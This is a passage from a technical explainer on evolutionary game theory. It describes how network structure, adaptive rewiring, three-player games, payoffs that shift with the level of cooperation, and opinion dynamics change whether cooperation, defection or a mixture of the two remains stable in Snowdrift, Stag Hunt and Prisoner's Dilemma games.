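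1. At a given moment, they calculate each player's chance of switching strategy if it were the next to update. Under the Fermi rule, this is the sum of the copying probabilities over all neighbours with the other strategy, divided by the player's degree.
2. The average of these chances, counting only defectors' switches, is the probability that the number of cooperators rises by one. Counting only cooperators' switches gives the probability that it falls by one.
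3. The difference between the two is the gradient of selection at that moment.
4. They average the gradient over all moments with the same number of cooperators, across many runs.

The simulations used 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours, 1,000 networks of each type and 20 million runs, starting from every possible number of cooperators. In a well-mixed population, this procedure reproduces the usual equation for the Fermi rule.

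The players faced a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = B and S = 1 − B, where B > 1. In a well-mixed population, the gradient is negative everywhere and cooperation disappears. On a random network where every player had four neighbours, the gradient was positive over a wide range of x and turned negative only at high levels of cooperation. The population then stayed near the upper point where the gradient crossed zero, as it would in a well-mixed Snowdrift game.

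The gradient had no positive range at the start of a run, when cooperators sat at random places, earned less than defectors and became fewer. As players copied their neighbours, the surviving cooperators ended up next to each other, and the gradient became positive. One example has B = 1.01, which is only just a Prisoner's Dilemma, and β = 10. At weak selection, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation predicts that defectors take over in all these games under pairwise comparison, so the coexistence depends on stronger selection.

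On Barabási–Albert networks, the gradient was negative below a threshold share of cooperators and positive above it, as in a Stag Hunt. Cooperation first had to spread to the hubs, and then it spread to everyone. With B = 1.25 and β = 0.1, one run that started with 50% cooperators ended in full cooperation and another ended in full defection. The threshold fell during a run, so if enough cooperators survived for long enough, it dropped below their share and they took over.

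No two-player game in a well-mixed population can reproduce this behaviour exactly, because the straight line g(x) crosses zero at most once between x = 0 and x = 1, while the measured gradient can cross it twice, near the bottom and near the top. Unequal degrees raise the lower crossing and push the upper one towards x = 1.

In a Snowdrift game, the lower threshold should matter less. A lone cooperator with k neighbours earns kS and each neighbouring defector earns T, so the cooperator earns more than they do if it has more than T/S neighbours. For the drivers, T/S is four. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator always earns less than its neighbours. This fits Santos and colleagues' finding that cooperators win throughout the Snowdrift quadrant on Barabási–Albert networks but not throughout the other two dilemmas.

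Changing how cooperators contribute can remove the coordination threshold even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) models pairs of players who can pay into a shared pot, which is multiplied and split equally. When cooperators paid a fixed amount in every game, a scale-free network again produced a threshold. When they divided one fixed amount among all their games, the gradient was positive for any share of cooperators above 0.6%, almost as in a Harmony game. A cooperating hub then receives money from many partners but pays no more than any other cooperator.

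On very unequal networks, the outcome also depends on a few players. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017, *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*) simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.3 and found that cooperation was certain to win in the widest range of games when inequality was intermediate. On more unequal networks, the result often depended on whether the best-connected players had started as cooperators. This dependence should be weaker in Snowdrift, where a defecting hub that has sharply reduced its own income can more easily become a cooperator.

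Inequality also helps less when everyone has many neighbours. In the pot game with a fixed payment per game, cooperation on scale-free networks hardly survived above an average of ten neighbours. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that, on well-connected networks, unequal degrees sustained cooperation only when players could also change their links.

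### Players who change partners

Physicists call a network adaptive when players can replace their neighbours, so that strategies and links change together. Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2009), in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, studied a Snowdrift game on such a network with 100,000 players and an average of 20 links each. The cost of shovelling was 0.8 times the benefit, so T = 1.67 and S = 0.33, and a well-mixed population would settle at 33% cooperators.

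At each step, the model picks one link at random. With probability p, one of the two players drops the other and links to a random player instead. Otherwise, one of the two copies the other's strategy. In both cases, the player whose strategy is doing better is more likely to prevail. A strategy's success is the average payoff of everyone in the population who uses it, so individual hubs have no special influence. The selection strength is 0.1 for copying and a separate parameter, α, for rewiring.

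When α was also 0.1, rewiring was almost random and the population settled into a mixture for every p. If rewiring is very fast, players meet nearly at random and the replicator equation applies. If it is very slow, the network is practically fixed, which changes the mixture only slightly when each player has 20 neighbours.

When α was 30, the outcome depended on p. At small p the mixture was still stable. Above a critical p, the share of cooperators began to rise and fall in a regular cycle. The cycle works as follows:

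1. By chance, cooperators earn slightly more than defectors.
2. Cooperators therefore keep their links more often when links are rewired, so links gather between cooperators. This raises their average payoff further, and more players copy them.
3. Cooperators become very common. A cooperator who now turns defector keeps its links, about 20 on average and most of them to cooperators, and earns T from each of these cooperators.
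4. The average payoff of defectors shoots up. Players copy them, and the population returns to a mixed state.

At higher p, the peaks of the cycle came closer to full cooperation and lasted longer. Zschaler and colleagues explained this with three equations that track the share of cooperators, the number of links between cooperators and the number between defectors. A single equation for the share of cooperators cannot produce lasting cycles.

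In these equations, full cooperation is a saddle point. Nearby populations move toward it in some directions and away in others, and they move more slowly the closer they are. When p reaches a second threshold, the peak of the cycle touches full cooperation, and a single cycle takes infinitely long. An infinite population observed at a random time would then be in full cooperation with probability one, although a few defectors could still invade. Cooperators do not win by earning more in the long run, since they and defectors earn the same on average over each complete cycle.

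For large α, the second threshold is about p = 0.952, or 20/21. At this value, 20 of every 21 steps are rewiring, and each changes one link. The remaining step is copying, and a change of strategy affects all of a player's links, about 20. Rewiring and copying therefore change links at about the same rate.

In a finite population of up to about 100, by contrast, cooperation can reach 100% by chance and then stays there. In a larger population, a few defectors remain. Cooperation is almost complete for a long time, until random fluctuations let the defectors spread and cooperation suddenly collapses. Cooperation then recovers, and the cycle repeats at irregular intervals that are longer in larger populations.

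Zschaler and colleagues found the cooperative phase over a large range of the cost-to-benefit ratio r, and full cooperation was stable at low r. The cycles were small when players judged a strategy only by the players next to the link in question, and larger when they included the neighbours' neighbours. Long cooperative periods appeared only when players had information about the whole population. Zschaler and colleagues think this wide information matters because it prevents a few players from collecting an unrealistic number of links, which would stop the cycles.

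*Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks* (2009) also reports cycles in Snowdrift, in a model where players gain and lose links. The cycles began gradually at r = 0.50 and stopped abruptly at r = 0.732, beyond which the population settled into a steady mixture. Cooperation increased when links appeared and disappeared on more widely separated time scales, and full cooperation could occur across the whole range of r from 0 to 1. According to the review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023), the push towards full cooperation that Zschaler and colleagues found also appears in other games and seems surprisingly generic.

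### Defectors without neighbours

*Disconnected-connected network transitions and phase separation driven by co-evolving dynamics* (2009) describes a Snowdrift model in which each player compares its earnings with what it expects its strategy to earn, rather than with other players' earnings. A player that earns less than it expects may switch strategy or replace a neighbour.

The population ends in one of two phases. In the first, cooperators form clusters and have cut all their links to defectors, who are left with no neighbours. This phase is frozen, so strategies and links no longer change. In the second, cooperators and defectors belong to the same connected network, and both strategies and links keep changing. Cooperators and defectors have very different average numbers of links in both phases, so the accompanying theory uses separate equations for the two groups.

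In the frozen phase, the population still contains defectors, so x is below 1, but every game is between two cooperators. This phase therefore does not clearly match either of the two usual outcomes. Which phase the population reaches depends on the payoffs and the initial share of cooperators.

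## Can full cooperation and a mixed population both be stable?

In a well-mixed population that plays a fixed two-player game, full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors cannot both be stable. Full cooperation is stable only if a few defectors among cooperators earn less than the cooperators, so g(x), the payoff advantage of cooperators when they make up a fraction x of the population, must be positive just below x = 1. A mixture is stable only if cooperators lose their advantage as they become more common, so g must fall through zero there. In a two-player game g is a straight line, so if it falls through zero it stays negative up to x = 1, and full cooperation is unstable.

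This also holds under Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction for regular networks, which keeps the line straight. Allowing more than two strategies doesn't let both be stable either. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, recounts Bishop and Cannings' 1978 proof that if a game between pairs has an evolutionarily stable state in which every strategy is present, it has no other evolutionarily stable state.

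Full cooperation and a mixed population can both be stable only if g is nonlinear in x or the outcome depends on a second variable besides x. Games in groups of three or more can make g nonlinear, as can payoffs that change with the level of cooperation. Both outcomes can also be stable when players respond to each other's opinions as well as to payoffs.

### Three players instead of two

Let d_k be what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when k of the other players in its group cooperate. A two-player game has two such gains, d_0 = S and d_1 = 1 − T. A three-player game has three, and in a well-mixed population

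g(x) = (1 − x)²d_0 + 2x(1 − x)d_1 + x²d_2

The weights are the chances that neither, one or both of the other two players cooperate. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that, in groups of any size, full defection is stable if the first nonzero gain is negative, and full cooperation is stable if the last nonzero gain is positive. The number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes along the sequence of gains, or is smaller by an even number.

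In a three-player game, a stable mixture alongside full cooperation therefore requires the signs +, −, +. That pattern has two sign changes, so it allows either two mixed equilibria or none. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, give the exact condition for two. In the notation used here it is

d_1 < −√(d_0 d_2)

The loss from cooperating when one other player cooperates has to be larger than the geometric mean of the other two gains.

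The snowdrift game can meet this condition with three drivers instead of two. Getting home is again worth 4, and clearing the road costs 3, split among those who shovel. If nobody else shovels, a driver who does gains 4 − 3 = 1. If one other driver shovels, the road gets cleared anyway, so joining in just costs 1.5. If both others shovel, joining in costs 1, but suppose the extra help gets everyone home early, which is worth another 2 to each driver. The three gains are then 1, −1.5 and 1, and g(x) is zero at 28% and 72% cooperators. A population that starts below 72% settles at 28%, and one that starts above it ends in full cooperation.

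If the early arrival is worth less than 1, full cooperation is not stable. If it is worth more than 3.25, the mixture disappears and everybody ends up shovelling. Bukowski and Miękisz construct a four-player game with two stable mixtures, which settles at either 25% or 75%.

### Pairs with diminishing returns and trios with increasing returns

In the three-driver game, the gain from cooperating falls and then rises. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) get the same effect in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* by combining two simpler games, neither of which has it alone.

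Both are public goods games. Each cooperator in a group pays a cost c. The first contribution produces a benefit b, and every further one produces δ times as much as the one before. All ℓ members of the group share the total equally, whether they paid or not. Returns diminish if δ is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. A player who contributes when k others do so gains (b/ℓ)δ^k − c. Averaging over randomly formed groups and dividing by c gives

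g(x) = (r/ℓ)[1 + (δ − 1)x]^(ℓ−1) − 1

Here r is b/c, a benefit-to-cost ratio, unlike the cost-to-benefit ratio that the same letter denotes in Hauert's snowdrift game.

This g(x) either always falls or always rises as x grows, so groups of a single size produce no new kinds of outcome. With diminishing returns, the population ends in full defection when r is below ℓ, in full cooperation when r is above ℓ/δ^(ℓ−1), and in a stable mixture when r is between the two, as in Snowdrift. With increasing returns, ℓ/δ^(ℓ−1) is below ℓ. When r is between them, the initial share of cooperators determines whether the population ends in full defection or full cooperation, as in a Stag Hunt.

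Now let a share θ of all games involve three players and the rest involve two, with separate values δ2 and δ3:

g(x) = (1 − θ){(r/2)[1 + (δ2 − 1)x] − 1} + θ{(r/3)[1 + (δ3 − 1)x]² − 1}

If δ2 is below 1 and δ3 is above 1, the first part falls along a straight line while the second rises ever more steeply. Their sum can fall at first and rise later, but it changes direction at most once because the first part's slope is constant while the second's keeps increasing. Llabrés and colleagues prove that the same holds for any two group sizes, so there are never more than two mixed equilibria. If both games have diminishing returns, or both have increasing returns, g never changes direction. Combining two kinds of pairwise game can't make g change direction either, because the sum of two straight lines is a straight line.

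To find the equilibria, it helps to write g(x) = r(A − Bx + Cx²) − 1, where

- A = (3 − θ)/6
- B = (1 − θ)(1 − δ2)/2 − 2θ(δ3 − 1)/3
- C = θ(δ3 − 1)²/3

The two solutions of g(x) = 0 are

x = [B ± √(B² − 4C(A − 1/r))]/(2C)

The lower equilibrium is the stable mixture, and the higher one is the threshold between it and full cooperation. As r rises, the two move towards each other until they meet at x = B/(2C) and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. This happens at r = 1/(A − B²/4C), and above this value full cooperation is the only stable state.

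Take r = 2.2, δ2 = 0.5, δ3 = 1.9 and θ = 0.25. If all games were between pairs, this would be a Snowdrift game that settles at 18% cooperators. If all were between trios, it would work like a Stag Hunt with a tipping point at 19%. Together they give a stable mixture at 13%, a divide at 42%, and stable full cooperation. Other values of r give the following outcomes:

| r | Stable outcomes | Divide between them |
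|---|---|---|
| below 2.05 | full defection | none |
| 2.05 to 2.18 | full defection, full cooperation | falls from 100% to 56% |
| 2.185 | 2% cooperators, full cooperation | 54% |
| 2.19 | 5% cooperators, full cooperation | 51% |
| 2.2 | 13% cooperators, full cooperation | 42% |
| 2.205 | 20% cooperators, full cooperation | 35% |
| above 2.21 | full cooperation | none |

Suppose r rises slowly in a population of defectors in which someone occasionally cooperates by mistake. Cooperation appears at r = 2.18, grows smoothly to 28%, and then jumps to 100%. If r then falls, full cooperation lasts down to 2.05 before it collapses.

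A mixed population and full cooperation are both stable only over a range of r that is 0.025 wide, about 1% of r. Changing δ3 alone never widens this range beyond about 0.07. It is wider when trios are rare but have strongly increasing returns, running from r = 2.07 to 2.18 when θ = 0.1 and δ3 = 2.8. Llabrés and colleagues likewise found that the region shrinks as three-player games become more common.

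The payoff differences that maintain the mixture are also tiny. At r = 2.2, cooperators have an advantage of 0.8% of the cost of contributing when they are very rare, and their largest disadvantage, when they make up 28% of the population, is 0.3%. Under the replicator equation, a small disturbance of the mixture takes about 140 units of time to halve, compared with 8.5 if all games were between pairs, so chance can move the population a long way. If players compare average payoffs per game under the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1, the share of cooperators should fluctuate by roughly 4 percentage points in a population of 12,000, the size that Llabrés and colleagues simulated. In a population of 1,000 the estimate is 15 points, which is more than the share of cooperators in the mixture, so the mixture would not last long.

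### Group games on a structured population

Llabrés and colleagues studied group games in a structured population using hypergraphs, networks whose links can join three players as well as two. They simulated 2,400 players, each taking part in an average of six pair games and two three-player games.

When everyone had the same number of games, the results followed the well-mixed equation closely. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to the Fermi rule and warn that it need not hold under other update rules. But the simulations used δ3 = 1.5, and with δ2 = 0.5 and θ = 0.25 the window exists only for δ3 between about 1.67 and 2.13, so they don't show whether the window would survive on such a hypergraph. A small network effect would be enough to close it. In the example with r = 2.2, raising g by 0.003 everywhere removes the mixture and leaves only full cooperation, while lowering it by a little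 over 0.008 replaces the mixture with full defection.

On scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players take part in many games, cooperation took hold at lower r. Bistability also appeared, although the same payoffs give a well-mixed population only one stable outcome at each r. In some cases, two different mixtures were stable alongside full defection or full cooperation. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to the hubs, which gather players of one strategy around them, so that the chance of meeting a cooperator is no longer x.

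The evidence for several mixtures is less direct than the evidence for bistability in the equations. Llabrés and colleagues ran simulations on ten hypergraphs for each setting, pooled the runs that had not become uniform, and counted the peaks in the distribution of x. From their description, two peaks could also appear if different hypergraphs settled at different levels.

The population reached full cooperation at a much lower r when the first 5% of cooperators were the hubs than when they were the players with the fewest games. Cooperation also spread more easily when the players with the most pair games had the most three-player games too.

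On a hypergraph, three players can share a group game without also playing each other in pairs. In a simplicial complex, they always do both. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) compares the two structures with equal numbers of games of each size and finds that the overlap between group and pair games breaks up the sudden jump to cooperation seen on hypergraphs.

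### Full defection or a mixture

Whether g bends downwards or upwards in the middle determines which outcomes can coexist. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a share θ of the games involve three players. These games have the same payoffs as the pair games when all players do the same or when one player deviates from the other two. There are two further payoffs, both for facing one cooperator and one defector: G for a cooperator and W for a defector. The advantage of cooperators becomes

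g(x) = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S + θHx(1 − x), with H = 2(G − W) + T − S − 1

This is the usual straight line plus a hump that is highest at 50% cooperators. In the main example, T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and G − W = 2.5, so g(x) = −0.5 + 6θx(1 − x). If fewer than a third of the games involve three players, g(x) is always below zero and everyone ends up defecting. Just above a third, a stable mixture suddenly appears at about 50% cooperators. When half of the games involve three players, cooperation survives only if more than 21% of the population cooperates at the start, and the population then settles at 79% cooperators. Full cooperation is never stable, because a lone defector earns T = 1.5. Simulations of 1,000 players on random hypergraphs agreed with these predictions.

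If g(x) bends the opposite way, full cooperation and a mixed population can both be stable. Consider the Harmony game with T = S = 0.5, and suppose that in groups of three, a player facing one cooperator and one defector earns 2.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. If half the games involve three players, g(x) = 0.5 − 3x(1 − x). The population settles at 21% cooperators unless it starts above 79%, in which case it ends in full cooperation. The pair game alone would lead to full cooperation from any mixed start, so adding the three-player games can keep most of the population defecting.

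Sudden transitions of this kind do not prove that group interactions are involved. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, notes that a jump with a bistable range is common in systems where cooperation reinforces itself. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) derives the same equation from pairwise encounters whose effects last a short time.

### Payoffs that change with the level of cooperation

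Two-player games can also have a bent g if the payoffs depend on how many people cooperate. In the model of Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, the population plays one game when nobody cooperates and another when everybody does. In between, each payoff is a weighted average of its values in the two games, with weights 1 − x and x. Call the payoffs T_1 and S_1 in the first game and T_2 and S_2 in the second. Substituting the averages into g gives

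g(x) = (1 − x)²S_1 + x(1 − x)(1 − T_1 + S_2) + x²(1 − T_2)

This has the same form as a three-player game with gains S_1, (1 − T_1 + S_2)/2 and 1 − T_2, so Bukowski and Miękisz's condition applies.

Suppose the first game is the two drivers' game (T = 1.6, S = 0.4) and the second is a Stag Hunt with T = 0 and S = −1. As more drivers shovel, it becomes less tempting to stay in the car but also worse to shovel alone. The population then settles at 24% cooperators if it starts below 56%, and reaches full cooperation if it starts above 56%. With the payoffs fixed at those of the first game, it would settle at 40% from any mixed start.

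The first game can even be a Harmony game. With T = 0.9 and S = 0.1 in the first game and the same Stag Hunt as the second, a population that starts with few cooperators settles at 11% cooperators. At that level the payoffs are those of a Stag Hunt, which would have no stable mixture if the payoffs were fixed. The mixture is stable here because any rise in cooperation makes S more negative, which puts cooperators at a disadvantage. Quetti and colleagues call such cases chimera games.

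If the second game is a Snowdrift game, full defection and a mixture can both be stable instead. For example, with a Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.2, S = −0.1) as the first game and a Snowdrift game (T = 2, S = 1) as the second, cooperation dies out if it starts below 13% and otherwise settles at 39%. When the second game is the Harmony game with T = 0 and S = 1, the model never has a stable mixture, because more cooperation always strengthens the incentive to cooperate. But if payoffs depend on x² instead of x, they change little until cooperation is common, and a population that starts with some Snowdrift games can get stuck in a mixture even though full cooperation is also stable.

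Payoffs may also respond after a delay. Quetti and colleagues show that this does not move the equilibria but can turn a stable mixture into a lasting cycle. By their formula, this happens in the drivers' example once the delay exceeds about 18 units of time. A large enough cycle could then lead the population to full cooperation.

### Feedback on individual links

In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) let the payoffs on each link depend on that link's own state. Two players play a Harmony game on a depleted link and a Prisoner's Dilemma on a rich one. Cooperation tends to make a link rich, which then favours defection, while defection tends to deplete it. What happens next therefore depends on the states of the links as well as on x.

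In a well-mixed population, this can make full cooperation and full defection both stable, even though neither of the two games is a Stag Hunt. The reason is clearest when links change state faster than players change strategy. With the switching probabilities that Betz and colleagues used in their simulations, a link is depleted 27% of the time if it joins two cooperators, 56% if it joins a cooperator and a defector, and 70% if it joins two defectors. Weighting the payoffs by these shares gives the average game:

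| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | 3.55 | 0.56 |
| a defector earns | 3.44 | 0.60 |

The best reply is to do what the other player does, as in a Stag Hunt, and the tipping point is at 31% cooperators. Betz and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who were all linked to each other. Links were updated in 70% of steps and strategies in the rest. Populations that started with 20% cooperators or fewer approached full defection, and those that started with 40% or more approached full cooperation. When populations started with 30%, the result varied from run to run.

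On sparse networks the bistability disappeared. With 10,000 players and ten random neighbours each, cooperation rose from every starting share tested, including 1%. With four neighbours each, whether random or on a square lattice, the population moved to an intermediate level of cooperation.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's shift is too small to explain the loss of bistability. Applied to the average game, it lowers the tipping point from 31% to 26% with ten neighbours and to 11% with four, but does not remove it. Their formula assumes weak selection, whereas these simulations used β = 5, and the average game leaves out which links are depleted around which players. Betz and colleagues' pair approximation includes both strong selection and the states of the links, and it reproduces the loss of bistability, although it is less accurate on the square lattice.

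Sparse networks also suppress the cycles that arise in this model when links change slowly. When only 5% of steps update links, the equations for a well-mixed population predict swings between long periods of almost full cooperation and almost full defection. In simulations of 1,000 players all linked to one another, chance ended the swings within one cycle and left only cooperators or only defectors. When each player had four neighbours, the swings died down and the population settled at about 57% cooperators.

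## What happens when players also influence each other's opinions?

Players may hold an opinion about cooperating as well as a strategy, and may sometimes change one to match the other. In a well-mixed population with fixed two-player payoffs, full cooperation and a mix of cooperators and defectors can then both be stable, which payoffs alone never allow. Amato, Díaz-Guilera and Kleineberg (2017), in *Interplay between social influence and competitive strategical games in multiplex networks*, found this in a model where opinions in favour of cooperating spread more easily than opinions against it. Without that bias, their equations lead to the same outcomes as the game alone.

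### A game on one layer, opinions on another

A multiplex network connects the same players through several sets of links, called layers. In the two-layer model used by Amato and colleagues, players play the game with their neighbours on the first layer and hear the opinions of their neighbours on the second. Each player has a strategy and an opinion, and each of these is either "cooperate" or "defect". The two can differ, as when a driver says that everyone should shovel but stays in the car.

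In each round, all players play with all their game neighbours and add up their payoffs. Each player then does one of two things. With probability 1 − γ, it updates its strategy and its opinion separately:

- For the strategy, it uses the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 2. If the random game neighbour earned 0.5 more, the player copies it 73% of the time.
- For the opinion, it picks a random neighbour on the opinion layer. It adopts that neighbour's opinion with probability β if the opinion is "cooperate" and with probability 1 − β if it is "defect".

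With probability γ, the player instead makes its action and opinion agree, either by acting on its opinion or by changing its opinion to match its action.

Here β is the bias of opinions, not the selection strength. The opinion rule is a biased form of the voter model, in which people adopt the opinion of a random neighbour regardless of payoffs. At β = 0.7, a player adopts a neighbour's opinion with probability 0.7 if it favours cooperation and 0.3 if it favours defection. Amato and colleagues argue that people are less likely to pass on opinions that others consider antisocial, and that media campaigns could also bias opinions in this way.

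In a well-mixed population, let x be the share of players who cooperate and y the share whose opinion is "cooperate". If players have k game neighbours on average, the two shares follow

dx/dt = (1 − γ)x(1 − x)tanh[k g(x)] + γ(y − x)

dy/dt = (1 − γ)(2β − 1)y(1 − y) + γ(x − y)

In the first equation, k g(x) is cooperators' total payoff minus defectors'. In the second, 2β − 1 is the difference between the two adoption probabilities, β and 1 − β. The last term of each equation pulls x and y together.

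The equations differ slightly from the published description, which gives each direction of alignment a 50% chance and so implies γ/2 instead of γ in the last terms. The thresholds Amato and colleagues report, T = 0.77 and T = 1.03 at S = −0.2, match the equations as printed. With γ/2, they would be 0.59 and 1.02.

### Three regions

Amato and colleagues mostly study γ = 0.2, β = 0.7 and k = 6. At these values, the S–T plane has three regions: one where only full cooperation is stable, as in a Harmony game, one where only a mixture is stable, as in Snowdrift, and one where both are stable.

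They follow the line S = −0.2 as T increases. A stable mixture appears at T of about 0.77, together with an unstable equilibrium, in a saddle-node bifurcation. Full cooperation loses its stability at about 1.03. Solving the equations along this line gives the following states, each with the share who cooperate and then the share who favour cooperating:

| T | Stable mixture | Unstable equilibrium | Full cooperation |
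|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | none | stable |
| 0.8 | 19%, 58% | 32%, 67% | stable |
| 0.9 | 16%, 56% | 51%, 78% | stable |
| 1.0 | 15%, 55% | 85%, 94% | stable |
| 1.2 | 14%, 54% | none | unstable |

The unstable equilibrium lies on the curve that separates populations heading for the mixture from those heading for full cooperation. The outcome depends on the starting opinions as well as the starting strategies, so the boundary is a curve rather than a single tipping point.

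With S = −0.2, the game is a Stag Hunt for T below 1 and a Prisoner's Dilemma for T above 1. Adding opinions changes the outcome in both games. At T = 0.6, the game alone leads to full defection if fewer than a third of players cooperate at the start, whereas the population with opinions reaches full cooperation from any mixed start. At T = 1.2, everyone defects in the game alone. With opinions, 14% cooperate, although more than half of all players say they favour cooperation.

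### Where full cooperation and full defection lose their stability

The upper threshold follows from asking what happens to a few defectors in a cooperative population. Let u be the small share of players who defect and v the small share whose opinion is "defect". Near full cooperation, the equations become

du/dt = −[(1 − γ)tanh(k(1 − T)) + γ]u + γv

dv/dt = γu − [(1 − γ)(2β − 1) + γ]v

Each share shrinks at the rate in its own bracket and grows through alignment with the other. Both die out if the two brackets are positive and their product is above γ². The threshold is therefore where

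[(1 − γ)tanh(k(1 − T)) + γ][(1 − γ)(2β − 1) + γ] = γ²

For γ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the second bracket is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52, so the first must be 0.04/0.52 = 0.077. This requires tanh(6(1 − T)) = −0.154, so T = 1.026. The threshold is the same for every S because cooperators hardly ever meet a defector when defectors are so rare.

Opinions therefore protect full cooperation against only a very small temptation to defect. Even at β = 1, when nobody ever adopts an opinion in favour of defecting, the threshold rises only to 1.034. One reason is that players compare total payoffs, so a defector gains T − 1 from each of six neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the threshold at β = 0.7 would be 1.008.

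Full defection is much easier to destabilize. Suppose nobody cooperates and a few players have the opinion "cooperate". Their number grows at rate 0.32 because of the bias and falls at rate 0.2 as players change their opinion to match their strategy, so the net growth rate is 0.12 even before anyone acts on the opinion. Players who act on it become cooperators, and their opinions then follow their strategy. Full defection is therefore unstable for every T and S at these values of β and γ.

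The same calculation for other values shows that full defection is unstable whatever the payoffs if 2β − 1 is at least γ. With γ = 0.2, this requires β to be at least 0.6. If the bias is weaker, full defection is stable in games where S is low enough.

### Why a mixture can persist beside full cooperation

When opinions have had time to settle for a given x, the second equation gives 0.32y(1 − y) = 0.2(y − x). More players then favour cooperation than practise it, and alignment turns some of them into cooperators. The effect on the direction of change is the same as raising the payoff advantage g(x) by

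L(x) = (1/6)artanh[(y − x)/(4x(1 − x))]

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For T = 0.9 and S = −0.2, the two add up as follows:

| Cooperators x | g(x) | L(x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.155 | 0.173 | 0.018 |
| 25% | −0.125 | 0.092 | −0.033 |
| 50% | −0.050 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| 75% | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.126 |

As the share of cooperators rises, the sum turns from positive to negative at 16%, a stable mixture, and back to positive at 51%, an unstable equilibrium. L(x) is large when cooperators are rare, because many players then favour cooperating but don't do it. Few such players remain as cooperation spreads. Below about 11% cooperators, L(x) outweighs any payoff disadvantage, because the chance of copying a better-earning neighbour cannot exceed 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the population settles just above this level.

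In a true Snowdrift game, both g(x) and L(x) fall as x rises, so their sum crosses zero at most once and there is still a single outcome. The boundary between full cooperation and a mixed population moves from T = 1 to T = 1.026, and the mixed populations contain somewhat more cooperators. In the game of the two drivers (T = 1.6, S = 0.4), 45% of players cooperate instead of 40%, and 75% favour cooperation. Harmony games still end in full cooperation. There are two stable outcomes only when S is below about −0.05, so the bistable games are Stag Hunts and some very mild Prisoner's Dilemmas.

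### Simulations with realistic layers

Amato and colleagues then simulated 10,000 players with an average of six neighbours on each layer. They started one set of runs with cooperation at 1% in both strategies and opinions, and another with it at 99% in both. For each start, they drew the line in the S–T plane beyond which more than half of the runs ended in full cooperation. The area between the two lines approximates the bistable region, though the result depends on how long the runs last. At β = 0.7, they found a sharp transition between runs that ended in full cooperation and runs that ended in a mixture.

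They compared random networks with layers that look more like real social networks. They built these layers by giving each player two hidden coordinates, popularity and similarity. Popular players have many links, and players mostly link to others close to them on a circle of similarity. The resulting layers have hubs and many triangles. The two layers can also be correlated, so that hubs on one tend to be hubs on the other, and players close together on one tend to be close together on the other.

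At β = 0.7, the Harmony-like region, where full cooperation wins, was larger on the realistic layers than on random networks, and largest when the two layers were correlated. At β = 0.5, where opinions have no bias, random networks gave nearly the same four regions as the well-mixed game without opinions. Correlated realistic layers again enlarged the Harmony-like region, making it larger than it was with biased opinions on random networks.

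Network structure can therefore matter as much as the bias. But hubs help cooperators even without opinions when players compare total payoffs. Comparing uncorrelated and correlated layers is more informative about the opinion model, since it leaves the structure of each layer unchanged.

### Long-lived clusters

When players who are close together on one layer are also close together on the other, the population can divide in the bistable region into local groups, some made up mostly of cooperators and others mostly of defectors. In one run by Amato and colleagues, with 5,000 players, T = 0.8, S = −0.4 and 10% cooperators at the start, such groups formed on their own and lasted for a very long time despite the randomness in copying. Amato and colleagues interpret these groups as a polarised society.

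For these payoffs, the mean-field equations allow only full cooperation or a mixture with about 12% cooperators. On the correlated layers, different regions seem to settle near different outcomes, so the whole population can end up almost anywhere in between. This would explain why the final share of cooperators varied so widely over 50 runs of 500,000 rounds each, with T = 0.6 and several values of S. The number and size of the groups differed by chance from run to run. An average over such runs may not be close to the result of any single run, and because the groups are metastable, the populations could still have changed after the runs ended.

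Such groups can also form without opinions. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* describes them in a single-layer Prisoner's Dilemma where only payoffs influence players. At T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, cooperation first fell, the remaining cooperators gathered in a few regions of the similarity circle, and cooperation then spread outwards from there. The final level of cooperation varied widely between runs, as it did when players also influenced each other's opinions.

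In a harsher game, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, cooperators who started at random places rarely lasted, but those who started side by side on the circle could. Their survival required:

- a group of more than about 1,000 players;
- an average clustering above 0.5;
- not too many large hubs, which in a network whose degrees follow a power law means an exponent above 2.5.

All three reduce the share of a group's links that lead outside it, where defectors can exploit cooperators. The layers in the opinion model had an exponent of 2.9 and many triangles, so they already favoured such groups. But the groups also need a player's opinion neighbours to be close by in the game layer, because otherwise alignment keeps bringing in strategies from other regions. This is probably why the groups appeared only when the layers were correlated.

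### How much depends on the bias

With β = 0.5, the second equation makes y equal to x at every equilibrium. The lift L(x) is then zero, and the mixed equilibrium alongside full cooperation disappears. Amato and colleagues likewise state that unbiased opinions follow the game in the mean-field model.

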